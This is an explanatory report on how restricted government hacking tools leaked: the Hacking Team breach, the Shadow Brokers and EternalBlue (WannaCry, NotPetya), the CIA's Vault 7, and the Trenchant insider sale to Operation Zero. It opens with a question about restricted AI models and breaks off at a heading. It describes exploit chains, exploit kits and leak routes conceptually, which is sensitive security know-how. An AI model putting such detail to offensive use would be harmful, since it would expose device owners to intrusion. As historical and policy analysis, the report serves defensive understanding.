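# How restricted government hacking tools leak, and what that implies for restricted AI models

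## Exploit kits and who is meant to hold them

Governments break into phones and computers to gather intelligence and evidence. Spies and suspects use the same phones as everyone else, so the hacking tools target ordinary consumer products, and anyone who obtains one can use it against anybody. Intelligence agencies and their suppliers therefore try to limit the tools to a small group of governments. Since 2015, several tools have leaked beyond that group, and thieves now use some of them to empty strangers' cryptocurrency wallets. How these tools leaked is also relevant to AI models with strong hacking ability, which some developers offer only to approved organisations. It is an open question how long such a restriction can last.

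### From a web page to control of a phone

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it to make a device do something its owner did not allow. A single exploit seldom gives an attacker much access to a modern phone, because the operating system runs each app, including the web browser, inside a *sandbox* that keeps it away from other apps' data. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a report on the spyware trade, explains that without this barrier any downloaded game could read all the owner's messages. An attacker who wants everything on the phone needs an *exploit chain*, which is several exploits run in sequence to get from initial access to full control.

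Google's analysts found one such chain in December 2022. Someone was sending phones in the United Arab Emirates links to a web page that attacked Samsung models. When a phone opened the page, a flaw in the browser let the attacker's code run inside the sandbox, and the next exploit broke out of it. Another exploit used a flaw in the driver for the phone's graphics chip to gain the privileges of a system process. From there the attacker could reach a flaw in the sound code of the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else on the device. Two more flaws leaked information from the kernel along the way. The attacker then installed the *payload*, the program delivered at the end of an attack, which in this case was spyware that captured data from chat and browser apps. The browser then opened Stack Overflow, a harmless website for programmers, and the user saw no sign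 of the infection.

Four of the six vulnerabilities in that chain were *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed or did not know about. The term also refers to exploits that use such flaws. The other two were *n-days*, vulnerabilities that have a fix but still work on devices that have not received it. Google had fixed the sandbox flaw in Chrome four months earlier, so the attackers made the link open in Samsung's browser, which was built on the same code but ran a few versions behind. Arm, which designed the graphics chip, had fixed its driver in January 2022, but almost a year later the newest Samsung firmware still lacked the fix, so even owners who had installed every update Samsung offered were exposed.

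A chain works only on certain devices and software versions. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) defines an *exploit kit* as one or more chains packaged with code that checks the visiting device and runs the chain that works on it. The iPhone kit described in Google's *Coruna* (2026) held 23 exploits in five chains and covered more than four years of Apple's software. Kits make attacks much easier for criminals, because the operator doesn't need to know in advance which phone a visitor has and barely needs to understand the exploits. The operator only has to bring people to the web page that hosts the kit, through a message, an advertisement or a *watering hole*, which is a legitimate website altered to attack its visitors. Some chains don't need a web page. The Israeli company NSO Group built one that infected an iPhone through a message its owner didn't have to open.

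### Who makes and holds the tools

Large intelligence agencies find many vulnerabilities themselves. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's 2017 essay on American electronic spying, describes how the United States bought zero-days and also searched for its own. The US intercepted the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, because a crash can point to an exploitable flaw.

Few agencies can work on that scale, and the ones that can are reluctant to share their tools. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why. The National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic espionage for the United States, wants access that lasts for years, and every use of an exploit risks exposing it. The FBI wants evidence for a trial, often against less sophisticated targets, and may have to defend its methods in court. NSA officials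 therefore have good reason to fear that the FBI would expose a valuable exploit in a short investigation. Many smaller agencies have a legitimate use for such tools but no prospect of building them, so defence contractors supply them. One contractor, L3Harris, has a subsidiary called Trenchant that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits.

Exploits are also sold in a more open market alongside the contractors, and Google divides its participants into four groups. Individual researchers find flaws, which they can report for a reward or sell. *Exploit brokers* buy exploits and resell them. *Surveillance vendors* combine exploits with spyware, servers and a control panel, and sell the package to governments; Google was tracking about 40 such companies in early 2024. Government customers, the fourth group, choose the targets and run the operations. Brokers differ a good deal in whom they will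 sell to. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. US officials said its network offered rewards for exploits against American-built software, according to MeriTalk's February 2026 news report *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

The vendors' share of the known attacks has grown. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and for the first time they attributed more of them to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. Of the 42 with an attribution, 18 were attributed to vendors and 15 to state groups, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026). Charrier and colleagues attributed another nine to groups seeking money. These numbers cover only detected attacks, and more than half of the 90 have no attribution. They also don't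 show that states are hacking less, because the vendors' customers are governments, and more governments can now use a zero-day without being able to find one.

### "Nobody but us"

A government agency that learns of a vulnerability can report it to the software's maker or keep it for its own use. Reporting it protects everyone who installs the fix but reduces the agency's access. Buchanan notes that the agency can still use the flaw against targets who are slow to update. Keeping the flaw secret lets the agency gather intelligence but leaves the country's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

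Codebreakers in the Second World War hardly faced this choice. German forces enciphered their messages on the Enigma machine and American forces used SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening their own encryption. The United States deployed SIGABA only where its troops could guard it, and ordered them to destroy the machines before an enemy could capture one. Today both sides use the same operating systems and phones. Schneier (2016) writes in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that "Either everyone is more secure, or everyone is more vulnerable." That is slightly too strong once a fix exists, since the fix protects a careful ministry sooner than a careless target, but it is correct for a flaw that nobody has reported.

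American officials' answer, which they called "nobody but us", was to close every hole that an adversary might use and keep only those that no one else could find or exploit. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but still takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. Few others could manage that, and Hayden thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw fixed.

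Hayden's example makes the doctrine look stronger than it is. An attack that needs four acres of supercomputers stays exclusive even after others have heard of it, because they would still have to build the computers. Buchanan lists other durable advantages, such as access to the cables that carry the world's traffic and legal power over American companies. The list also includes knowledge of a software vulnerability that an adversary is unlikely to find, which is a much weaker advantage. A finished browser exploit runs on cheap equipment, so it stays exclusive only until someone else discovers the flaw or copies the file.

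*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) presents figures from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities per year. If that rate held steady, outsiders would rediscover about a third of them within 6.9 years, although the percentage depends heavily on the time interval used.

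For a single year, the assumption looks fairly safe, and the official case for secrecy relies on a similar one. In November 2017 the White House published the rules US agencies use to decide which flaws to disclose, along with a statement by its cybersecurity coordinator, reproduced in *Document* (Sauter, 2017). The coordinator called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since adversaries would continue their own programmes, and added that disclosure would probably not fix the flaws those adversaries were using. That follows if two countries' collections of flaws overlap little.

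Rediscovery rates leave out theft, however. The NSA kept a powerful Windows exploit named EternalBlue, betting that it could keep the secret and that no adversary would find the flaw independently. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's material, and other attackers reworked EternalBlue and infected hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not yet installed Microsoft's fix. The coordinator did acknowledge a duty to guard vulnerabilities as carefully as the armed forces guard their weapons. But copying an exploit, unlike stealing a missile, leaves the original in place, so the holder may learn of the loss only when somebody else's attack comes to light.

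### What a restriction consists of

Some "restricted" hacking tools are controlled much more tightly than others. Inside an agency, restriction mostly means classification, so only people with clearance may handle the tool and the law punishes those who disclose it. A contractor also limits who can buy its tools. Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, admitted in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* described them as products for the US government and select allies only. Companies that sell abroad may also need an export licence, which gives their own government a say over who buys.

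A surveillance vendor's contract can be much more detailed. Google examined a price proposal from Intellexa, a vendor then based in Greece, that had surfaced on a cybercrime forum. For €8 million, a government could infect phones through a link, with a limit of 100 infections in total and ten devices running the spyware at a time. The phones had to be in the customer's own country and use its SIM cards, though coverage of five more countries was available for another €1.2 million. Spyware that survived a restart cost €3 million extra. If a software maker fixed one of the exploited flaws during the first year, Intellexa promised a replacement exploit.

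Classification, customer lists and licences give people a reason not to pass a tool on, but they don't change the tool, which works as well for a thief as for an approved customer. Intellexa's limits could be firmer, because a vendor that controls the running system can build a cap on infections into the software. These limits hold only as long as the customer depends on the vendor.

### Code, access and knowledge

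*Leakage* occurs when anyone other than the intended holders obtains a restricted tool or access to it. *Proliferation* is the spread of a tool or its techniques to more users. A leak can give outsiders the code, access to a running tool, or knowledge of how the tool works. The holder's chance of undoing the damage depends on which of these leaked.

Anyone with the code can run it without permission, alter it and pass it on, and the original holder cannot recall it. The code stops working only when a fix reaches people's devices, and a kit with many exploits requires a series of fixes.

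Access means being able to use a tool that somebody else maintains. A customer, a friendly government the customer lends access to, or an intruder who gets into the control panel can attack people without possessing the exploits. The supplier can cut any of them off, but until it does, access may be worth more than the code, because a supplier like Intellexa replaces exploits that stop working.

A vendor that sells access still exposes some of its code, because an exploit has to reach the target's device to work. Vendors try to expose as little as they can. The links used in the Emirates worked only once, which makes it hard for an investigator to retrieve the exploit chain later. The Italian vendor RCS Lab left exploits out of its fake Android apps, which downloaded them from a server after installation, and Google's analysts never got to examine those exploits. Researchers recovered the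 exploits for the first two stages of NSO Group's zero-click chain, but had to infer that at least one more existed.

Knowledge of how an exploit works stays useful longest, because a programmer who has studied how it gets past a particular defence can use the same method with a different vulnerability. In the case of Coruna, Google concluded that several groups had acquired advanced techniques that they could combine with newly found flaws. No supplier can revoke a technique, and fixing one vulnerability may not stop it from working with others.

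How much of an exploit kit gets out depends on how it leaks. The Shadow Brokers released exploits from a whole collection. Williams picked out components over a period of years (April 2022 to August 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Someone who copies a tool from an attack gets only the stages that reached the device.

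| Route out | What escapes | Steps that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen archive | Code in bulk, with any manuals and notes stored beside it | Publication; other attackers rework the code; mass delivery to devices without the fix |
| Insider sale | Selected code, often still secret from the software's maker | Resale through a broker; use by the broker's customers; further resale, possibly down to criminals |
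| Copying from use | The stages that reached the target, and the techniques in them | Rebuilding of the missing stages; use against new targets; publication, if defenders made the copy |

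## Theft of whole archives: the NSA, the CIA and Hacking Team

Between 2015 and 2017, the Italian surveillance vendor Hacking Team, the NSA and the CIA each lost a large store of hacking tools. Developers like to keep their tools in one place because they reuse each other's code and often need older versions. A thief who gets into the store can therefore take years of work at once, along with the manuals. In all three cases, somebody then posted material from the store online for anyone to download.

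### Hacking Team

On 5 July 2015, an intruder who used the name Phineas Fisher posted a link on Hacking Team's hijacked Twitter account to about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, files and source code. In August 2014 the same person had broken into Gamma Group, which made the competing FinFisher spyware, and leaked its price lists, according to SC Media's *The enduring mystery of hacker Phineas Fisher* (2026).

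Vice's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* reconstructs the six-week break-in from sealed Italian court documents. On 22 May the intruder got in through an outdated firewall. The company had already installed a newer one but left the old one running because, a former employee said, one person still used it. On 6 June the intruder broke into the computers of both system administrators and copied 290 gigabytes, which made up most of what later appeared online. Hacking Team kept its source code on a separate development network, but the administrators had linked that network to the commercial one so they wouldn't have to walk to another floor to manage it. The intruder crossed the link on 21 June and copied the source code on 4 July. The chief operations manager later told investigators that nobody had the job of updating software, and that the company avoided stricter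 security because it would slow development.

The files included an exploit for a zero-day in Adobe Flash Player, a browser plug-in that many websites then needed for video and animation. Criminals who ran exploit kits already had servers, payloads and a supply of visitors, so they only had to add the new exploit. F-Secure's *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* recorded a rise in attacks on Flash from 6 July, the day after the leak, and listed six criminal kits that had taken up the exploit. Adobe published a warning on 7 July and a fix on 8 July, and the attacks began to decline about two days later. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that one of the kits was spreading CryptoWall 3.0, which is *ransomware*, a program that encrypts victims' files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them.

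Hacking Team's own documentation helped the criminals, because a note stored with the exploit listed the versions of Flash and the browsers it worked on. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, called this one of the fastest documented cases of criminals adopting a leaked exploit, and thought the detailed instructions might explain the speed. Adobe's fix closed only one of the vulnerabilities. Within days researchers found an exploit for a second Flash zero-day in the archive, and Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* describes another for the Windows kernel.

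Phineas Fisher showed no regret when Vice pointed out that government hackers and criminals had since reused some of the source code. "The threat is all the government hacking tools that are still secret," the hacker replied. This argument has some merit, because Adobe fixed the Flash flaw only after the leak, and until then Hacking Team's customers could use it against anyone. But the hacker published the exploit before Adobe had a fix, so for three days criminals could also use it against any Flash user.

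The leak contributed to Hacking Team's downfall. The company's founder, David Vincenzetti, accused five former employees of the break-in. An Italian judge found the accusation groundless and closed the investigation in July 2018 without identifying a culprit. According to SC Media, investigators still had no concrete evidence of Phineas Fisher's identity as of July 2026.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA exploits for firewalls. The group encrypted about 40% of its files and put them up for auction, promising to release everything publicly if bids reached roughly half a billion dollars. When Fortune (2016) reported on the auction, the group had received about $24. The exploits were real, although most observers took the auction for a publicity stunt. Fortune later reported that Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper and the Chinese company Topsec all had to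 issue fixes quickly. The files dated from autumn 2013, so some of these flaws had apparently stayed secret for about three years, which is consistent with the "nobody but us" doctrine. The leak then made them available to everyone on the same day.

At the end of October the group released a list of computers that the NSA had supposedly used to relay its attacks. In early April 2017 it gave away the password to the files it had failed to sell (Dissent, 2017, *Shadow Brokers Publish the Password*). On 14 April it published a collection of Windows exploits, including EternalBlue.

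The NSA had been using EternalBlue for more than five years. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes Washington Post reporting that the people who deployed it marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it got loose. The Post also reported that some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept it secret. Former NSA director Keith Alexander said the agency reports about 90% of the flaws it discovers to the software's makers, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. That figure is only partly reassuring, because an agency would tend to keep the most useful flaws, which are also the most dangerous in other hands.

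After the NSA learned that somebody had stolen EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit 31 days later, so it was already an n-day when the public got it. But NSA officials did not tell the public how severe the flaw was, according to a news report that Malware News reproduced. Administrators could see that Microsoft had issued an important update, but had no way of knowing that somebody had stolen a working exploit refined over years.

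### WannaCry and NotPetya

According to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, attackers were using EternalBlue before the end of April, and the security company Proofpoint thought these attacks might have been larger than the WannaCry attack that followed. They drew little notice at the time. On 12 May, 28 days after EternalBlue was published, the WannaCry program began locking computers around the world. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

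WannaCry was ransomware, like CryptoWall, but it was also a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself. An exploit kit works only when someone visits a web page, whereas EternalBlue required nothing from the user. It attacked the Windows service that shares files between computers. That service accepts messages from other machines, and a malformed message could make it run the attacker's code. Each computer that WannaCry infected searched for others with the same flaw and infected those too. If infections doubled every hour, a single infected computer would become more than 260,000 in 18 hours with no further work from the attackers. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, but by then the worm has reached most of them.

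A worm can also get past a partial defence. It can enter an organisation's network through one neglected computer exposed to the internet, then attack machines that outsiders could not reach directly.

The WannaCry attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office. SC Magazine put the number above 300,000. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services in England, although the NHS was not a specific target. It infected 34 of these trusts and locked them out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but still had disruption, for instance because staff shut down email as a precaution and used pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 general practices.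 NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. Hospitals in five areas had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, and the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost.

WannaCry tried to contact a certain web domain before locking a device, and did not lock the device if the domain responded. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher discovered this and activated the domain, which stopped the program from locking any more machines.

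The auditors found that every infected NHS organisation had Windows computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, whose fix had been available for 59 days, and the health service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April. These findings bear on a dispute about who was to blame. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for hoarding exploits and compared the theft to the American military losing Tomahawk missiles. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, called it "nonsense" to think everything would be fine if the agency disclosed every flaw it found.

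The NHS's experience partly supports Ledgett, since many computers were still unprotected despite a fix and two months of warnings. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it began using it, the NHS would have had more than five years to install the fix. Microsoft was still supporting Windows XP then, so the oldest machines would have received the fix too.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after Microsoft's fix. ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* reports that the White House attributed it to the Russian military. The attackers had broken into the servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and sent NotPetya out as a software update. It then spread inside each network in two ways, according to the trade publication Smarter MSP. It used EternalBlue to enter unpatched computers. It also used Mimikatz, a tool that did not come from the NSA, to collect passwords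 from the memory of infected computers, and with those passwords it could enter other machines, even patched ones. A company that had updated nearly all its computers could still lose most of them, because one unpatched machine might hold an administrator's password.

The most common estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. Shields (2022), in *NotPetya Malware Attack*, traces that number to the White House through the journalist Andy Greenberg, who wrote a book about the Russian hackers responsible. The White House's public statement mentioned only "billions of dollars" of damage across several continents. The $10 billion is best read as an official's rough total, and EternalBlue caused only part of it. NotPetya would have spread a long way using stolen passwords alone, though nobody has worked out how far.

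### Who took the NSA's tools

Nobody has publicly identified the thief. When the Shadow Brokers first appeared, most experts thought that someone had found one of the NSA's *staging servers*, according to *Who Is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* (Schneier, 2017). Staging servers are outside computers that the agency's hackers attack from, so that a victim can't easily trace the traffic back to the NSA. The hackers have to keep their tools on these servers, so a thief could have taken the tools without getting into the NSA itself.

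Dave Aitel, a former NSA research scientist, disagreed. He told Business Insider that the files didn't look like the contents of such a server (*Experts have two theories for how top secret NSA data was stolen*). Some former NSA employees shared his doubts and suspected a mole.

Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been hoarding the agency's secrets at home, was an obvious suspect. The FBI arrested him in August 2016. He was in custody during most of the releases, so he can't have published those himself, although someone else could have got the files from him. Prosecutors never charged him with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

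Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, argued that if a foreign government was behind the releases and had a mole inside the NSA, the mole had probably been arrested before the releases began. He reasoned that no intelligence service would publish a spy's material while the spy was still in danger, because it would never recruit another. This is a sensible inference about governments, but it doesn't apply to an insider who acted alone out of anger. Investigators took that possibility seriously in 2017 and contacted several former NSA employees, according to IBTimes UK. emptywheel's *Shadow Brokers and the “Second Source”* was sceptical, reporting that the journalist behind the story had confirmed that the government was still testing theories and had no specific insider in mind.

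This difference affects how an agency could prevent another leak. An insider's theft is a failure of the rules at headquarters, but stricter rules there would not have protected a staging server, which is exposed because the agency uses its tools. A Chinese group had also been using some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, probably after copying them from NSA attacks.

Researchers are still learning new things from the archive. In 2026 SentinelOne's *fast16* described a sabotage program from 2005 that secretly altered the results of high-precision calculations. The program's name had been in the Shadow Brokers' files since 2017, in a list of instructions for NSA operators who came across other hackers' programs. The entry for fast16 contained the words "Nothing to see here".

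### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft fixed the EternalBlue flaw, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. According to Fortune (2024), the files showed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones abroad and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

A court has established who leaked the CIA's files. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, abused his administrator privileges to take them and sent them to WikiLeaks in 2016, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024). Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for the agency's response to his earlier security breaches. Juries convicted him in 2022 and 2023, and on 1 February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison. Most of the sentence was for the leak, but part was for possessing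 images of child sexual abuse. RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case* calls the sentence the longest yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying.

A CIA task force investigated how the leak happened, and a redacted version of its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is now public. Schulte's unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, built its tools on a development network called DevLAN. Users shared administrator passwords, and anyone on the network could see old data indefinitely. The unit had no effective controls on removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools weren't separated from one another, so someone who needed one could reach many. The task force concluded that the unit had concentrated on building weapons "at the expense of securing their own systems". The agency applied stricter safeguards to its main office network than to DevLAN, though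 DevLAN complied with all the CIA's requirements at the time.

DevLAN also kept no adequate record of what its users did, so the CIA still could not say how much it had lost. The task force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. Investigators were confident that WikiLeaks had everything from two parts of the network, the source code repository and the site where developers shared notes and documents.

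The task force was less sure about the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. It thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, because it was better protected and, at several terabytes, would have been hard to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of some tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. That last argument is the weakest, since a publisher might hold back its best material, and WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of what it had.

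By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published descriptions of 35 tools, with user guides and a limited amount of source code. The material mostly showed how the CIA worked, and much less of it was code that criminals could run right away. The reported harm fell mainly on the CIA. The agency had to shut down some operations, and its adversaries learned its techniques, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020). Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) notes that the security company Symantec could now connect the CIA to a hacking group it had been tracking since 2011. The judge who sentenced Schulte said he had no doubt the damage was massive but that its full extent would probably never be known.

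### Separation and detection

The CIA and Hacking Team had both weakened their own barriers to work faster. But if the task force is right about the Gold folder, keeping the finished tools separate protected those tools even from a thief with administrator privileges. The task force recommended dividing all tools, people and networks in the same way, so that each person could reach only what the job required. Such divisions make it harder for developers to reuse each other's work.

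Neither Hacking Team nor the CIA noticed the theft of its files in time to act. Hacking Team found out when its Twitter account announced the leak. The CIA found out from WikiLeaks about a year after the files were stolen, and had no plan to limit the damage if its tools became public. The NSA did somewhat better, since its warning gave Microsoft a chance to patch the flaw before the exploit became public, whereas Adobe had no such chance. Even so, EternalBlue did far more harm as an n-day than the Flash exploit did as a zero-day, largely because it was well suited to use in a worm.

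All three thefts are public knowledge because somebody chose to publish the files. The CIA's task force admitted that if the thief had been working for a foreign state and had published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's other systems of this kind. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably over-represent thieves who wanted attention. A thief who means to use or sell a stolen exploit has good reason to keep quiet, because the exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw.

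## Insiders who sell: the Trenchant case

Peter Williams stole exploits from Trenchant to sell them, and the company did not learn that any of its code was missing until two and a half years after he first approached a buyer. The fullest public account is Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court papers. Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's counterpart to the NSA. In 2016 he joined Linchpin Labs, a small firm that sold hacking tools to Australia and its allies. L3Harris bought Linchpin and another Australian firm, Azimuth Security, in 2018 and merged them to form Trenchant. Its customers are intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

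Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the internet. An air gap keeps out remote hackers, but Williams had "super user" access, so he could view all the data on the network, including the tools and the logs of everyone's activity. He downloaded code to a portable hard drive in Washington and in Sydney and moved it to a personal computer, where he removed anything that pointed to himself or the company. He then sent the code to his buyer over encrypted channels.

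The Justice Department says the thefts ended in August 2025, when he confessed, but the last delivery described in the court papers was in June.

Prosecutors call the stolen goods Items 1 to 8 and have never disclosed which software the items target. Trenchant sold some products as complete tools and others as separate parts, so an item could be anything from a single part of an exploit chain to a nearly complete hacking tool. This uncertainty also affects the inference that Williams's sales contributed to Coruna, the iPhone hacking kit.

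### The contracts with Operation Zero

Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought the code, was less than a year old when Williams contacted it in April 2022. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, lists its founding date as 27 September 2021. The company's legal name is Matrix LLC, its address is in St Petersburg, and Sergey Zelenyuk is its director and sole owner.

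The company advertised publicly. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, it called itself the "only Russian-based zero-day vulnerability purchase platform". In September 2023 it announced on X that it was raising its payments for some mobile phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million, and said it was buying for a "non-NATO country".

Advertisements like these make it easier for an insider to sell stolen code. Normally he has to find a buyer, and anyone he approaches might report him. Williams could write directly to a company that had announced what it wanted. Prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market. He opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor, and it isn't clear whether the company ever knew who he was.

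He signed a separate contract for each item. The price of Item 1 was about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, with further payments once the company had confirmed that the exploit worked. Under one contract he would provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. He could also earn more by updating an exploit, for instance to get around a fix from the software's maker. In December 2023 he agreed to sell Item 2 for $2 million, which prosecutors found consistent with Operation Zero's advertised rates. In June 2025 he sold Item 8 for $500,000, with $300,000 due that month and the rest in two later instalments.

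The contracts were worth up to $4 million, but Williams received only $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The instalments explain the difference. The contract for Item 2 alone was worth more than everything he collected. Paying in stages protected Operation Zero, which could stop paying if a fix suddenly made an exploit worthless. It also gave Williams a reason to keep the flaws secret after handing over the code.

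The support clauses made the leak worse than a single theft of files. Williams still worked at the company that developed the exploits, so he was well placed to supply new versions when a fix broke the old ones. Operation Zero was paying for something close to the maintenance that surveillance vendors offer governments.

### What happens after the first sale

Once a broker has the code, it can sell the same exploit to several customers, and each customer can pass it on. The original seller has little power to prevent this. Williams could have refused to supply updates, but he could hardly go to court to enforce a contract he had signed under a false name to sell stolen code.

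Williams sold Operation Zero at least one more tool after learning that his code had spread. He told the FBI that he had recognised code he "wrote and sold" to Operation Zero being used by a broker in South Korea. The word "wrote" suggests that he was the author of some of what he stole, which would help explain how he recognised it.

When the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, it confirmed that the company had resold some of the tools. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* quotes officials as saying these tools went to "at least one unauthorized user". Officials did not name that user or say how many of the eight items it received.

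Resale is also risky for the broker, because each additional user makes it more likely that a defender will capture the exploit and get the flaw fixed. This gives a broker some reason to limit its sales. But Operation Zero paid Williams partly in instalments that depended on the exploits continuing to work, so he would also lose money if the flaws were fixed, even though the broker alone decided how widely to sell.

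At sentencing, Williams's lawyer said that Williams had sold only the tools he considered "least likely to create harm". He also said that Operation Zero had commercial customers as well as government ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams "knew or intended" that it would resell the exploits to the Russian government. That may be true, but it is a weak excuse. The broker publicly listed the Russian government among its customers, and a seller who doesn't know where his exploits will go has no basis for thinking that they will do little harm.

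Outsiders know little more about the buyers than Williams did. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in the supply chain for hacking tools and calls their opacity a gap in current policy. By the time a software maker finds that attackers are exploiting one of its flaws, the exploit may have been resold several times since its first sale.

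The public evidence of harm to victims is thin. When Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. At sentencing, Pirro said the tools would have allowed Russia to access millions of devices. These statements describe probable use and potential access, and neither identifies a victim. The court sealed the statements in which Trenchant and the American intelligence agencies described the damage.

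The sale could harm Western agencies even if no one used the exploits against new victims. If the exploits reached Russian intelligence, its analysts could study them and check Russian officials' devices for signs of the same attack. They might then discover operations that Trenchant's customers were already running.

### The thief oversees the leak inquiry

In October 2024 Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager. That month the FBI warned the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling a component of one of its products. The code was still recognisable, although Williams had tried to remove identifying information from it.

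The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams, the thief, oversee the person conducting it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. This reasonably answered whether an outsider had broken in, but it did not rule out theft by someone with authorized access, a possibility Williams was best placed to raise.

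Trenchant then suspected one of its developers instead. In February 2025 it called him to its London office for what he believed was a team-building exercise. Williams appeared on a video call and told him the company suspected him of working for another firm. Trenchant seized his devices, suspended him and later fired him. The developer told the news site TechCrunch he had learned from colleagues that the company also suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it and said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome.

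Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for Williams's crimes. They have not accused him of framing the developer, and it is unknown whether any of the eight items targeted Chrome. Uren points out that Williams both led the investigation and fired the developer. Whatever Williams intended, the dismissal gave colleagues a false explanation for the leak, and he kept stealing and selling code afterward.

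The FBI had begun its own investigation in November 2024. Williams sold Item 8 in June 2025 and sent the code only days before agents interviewed him on 2 July. They asked him how someone could take code from the secure network without setting off an alarm. He suggested that a person with access could copy it to a phone or an external drive, which was how he had done it. On 6 August, about an hour into a second interview, the agents showed him copies of his contracts, receipts for the cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant fired him the same day.

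CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case. But their safeguards left Williams with too much power. He could read every tool and log and carry a hard drive out of the office, and he oversaw the search for the leaker. Requiring two people to approve each export of code would have made the theft harder, as would sending the results of the inquiry to someone without access to the code.

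Uren expects governments to press contractors for stronger *personnel security*, the vetting and monitoring of staff, rather than stop buying from them. Vetting alone might not have caught Williams. He had spent years in a signals intelligence agency, and nobody has identified what made him start selling in April 2022. He told the court that he was suffering from depression, burnout and money troubles. Prosecutors replied that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts and wanted a more luxurious life. A high salary also makes expensive purchases look less suspicious. In June 2025, with the FBI already investigating, he put down $300,000 on a $1.5 million house in Washington.

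### The sentence and the disputed loss

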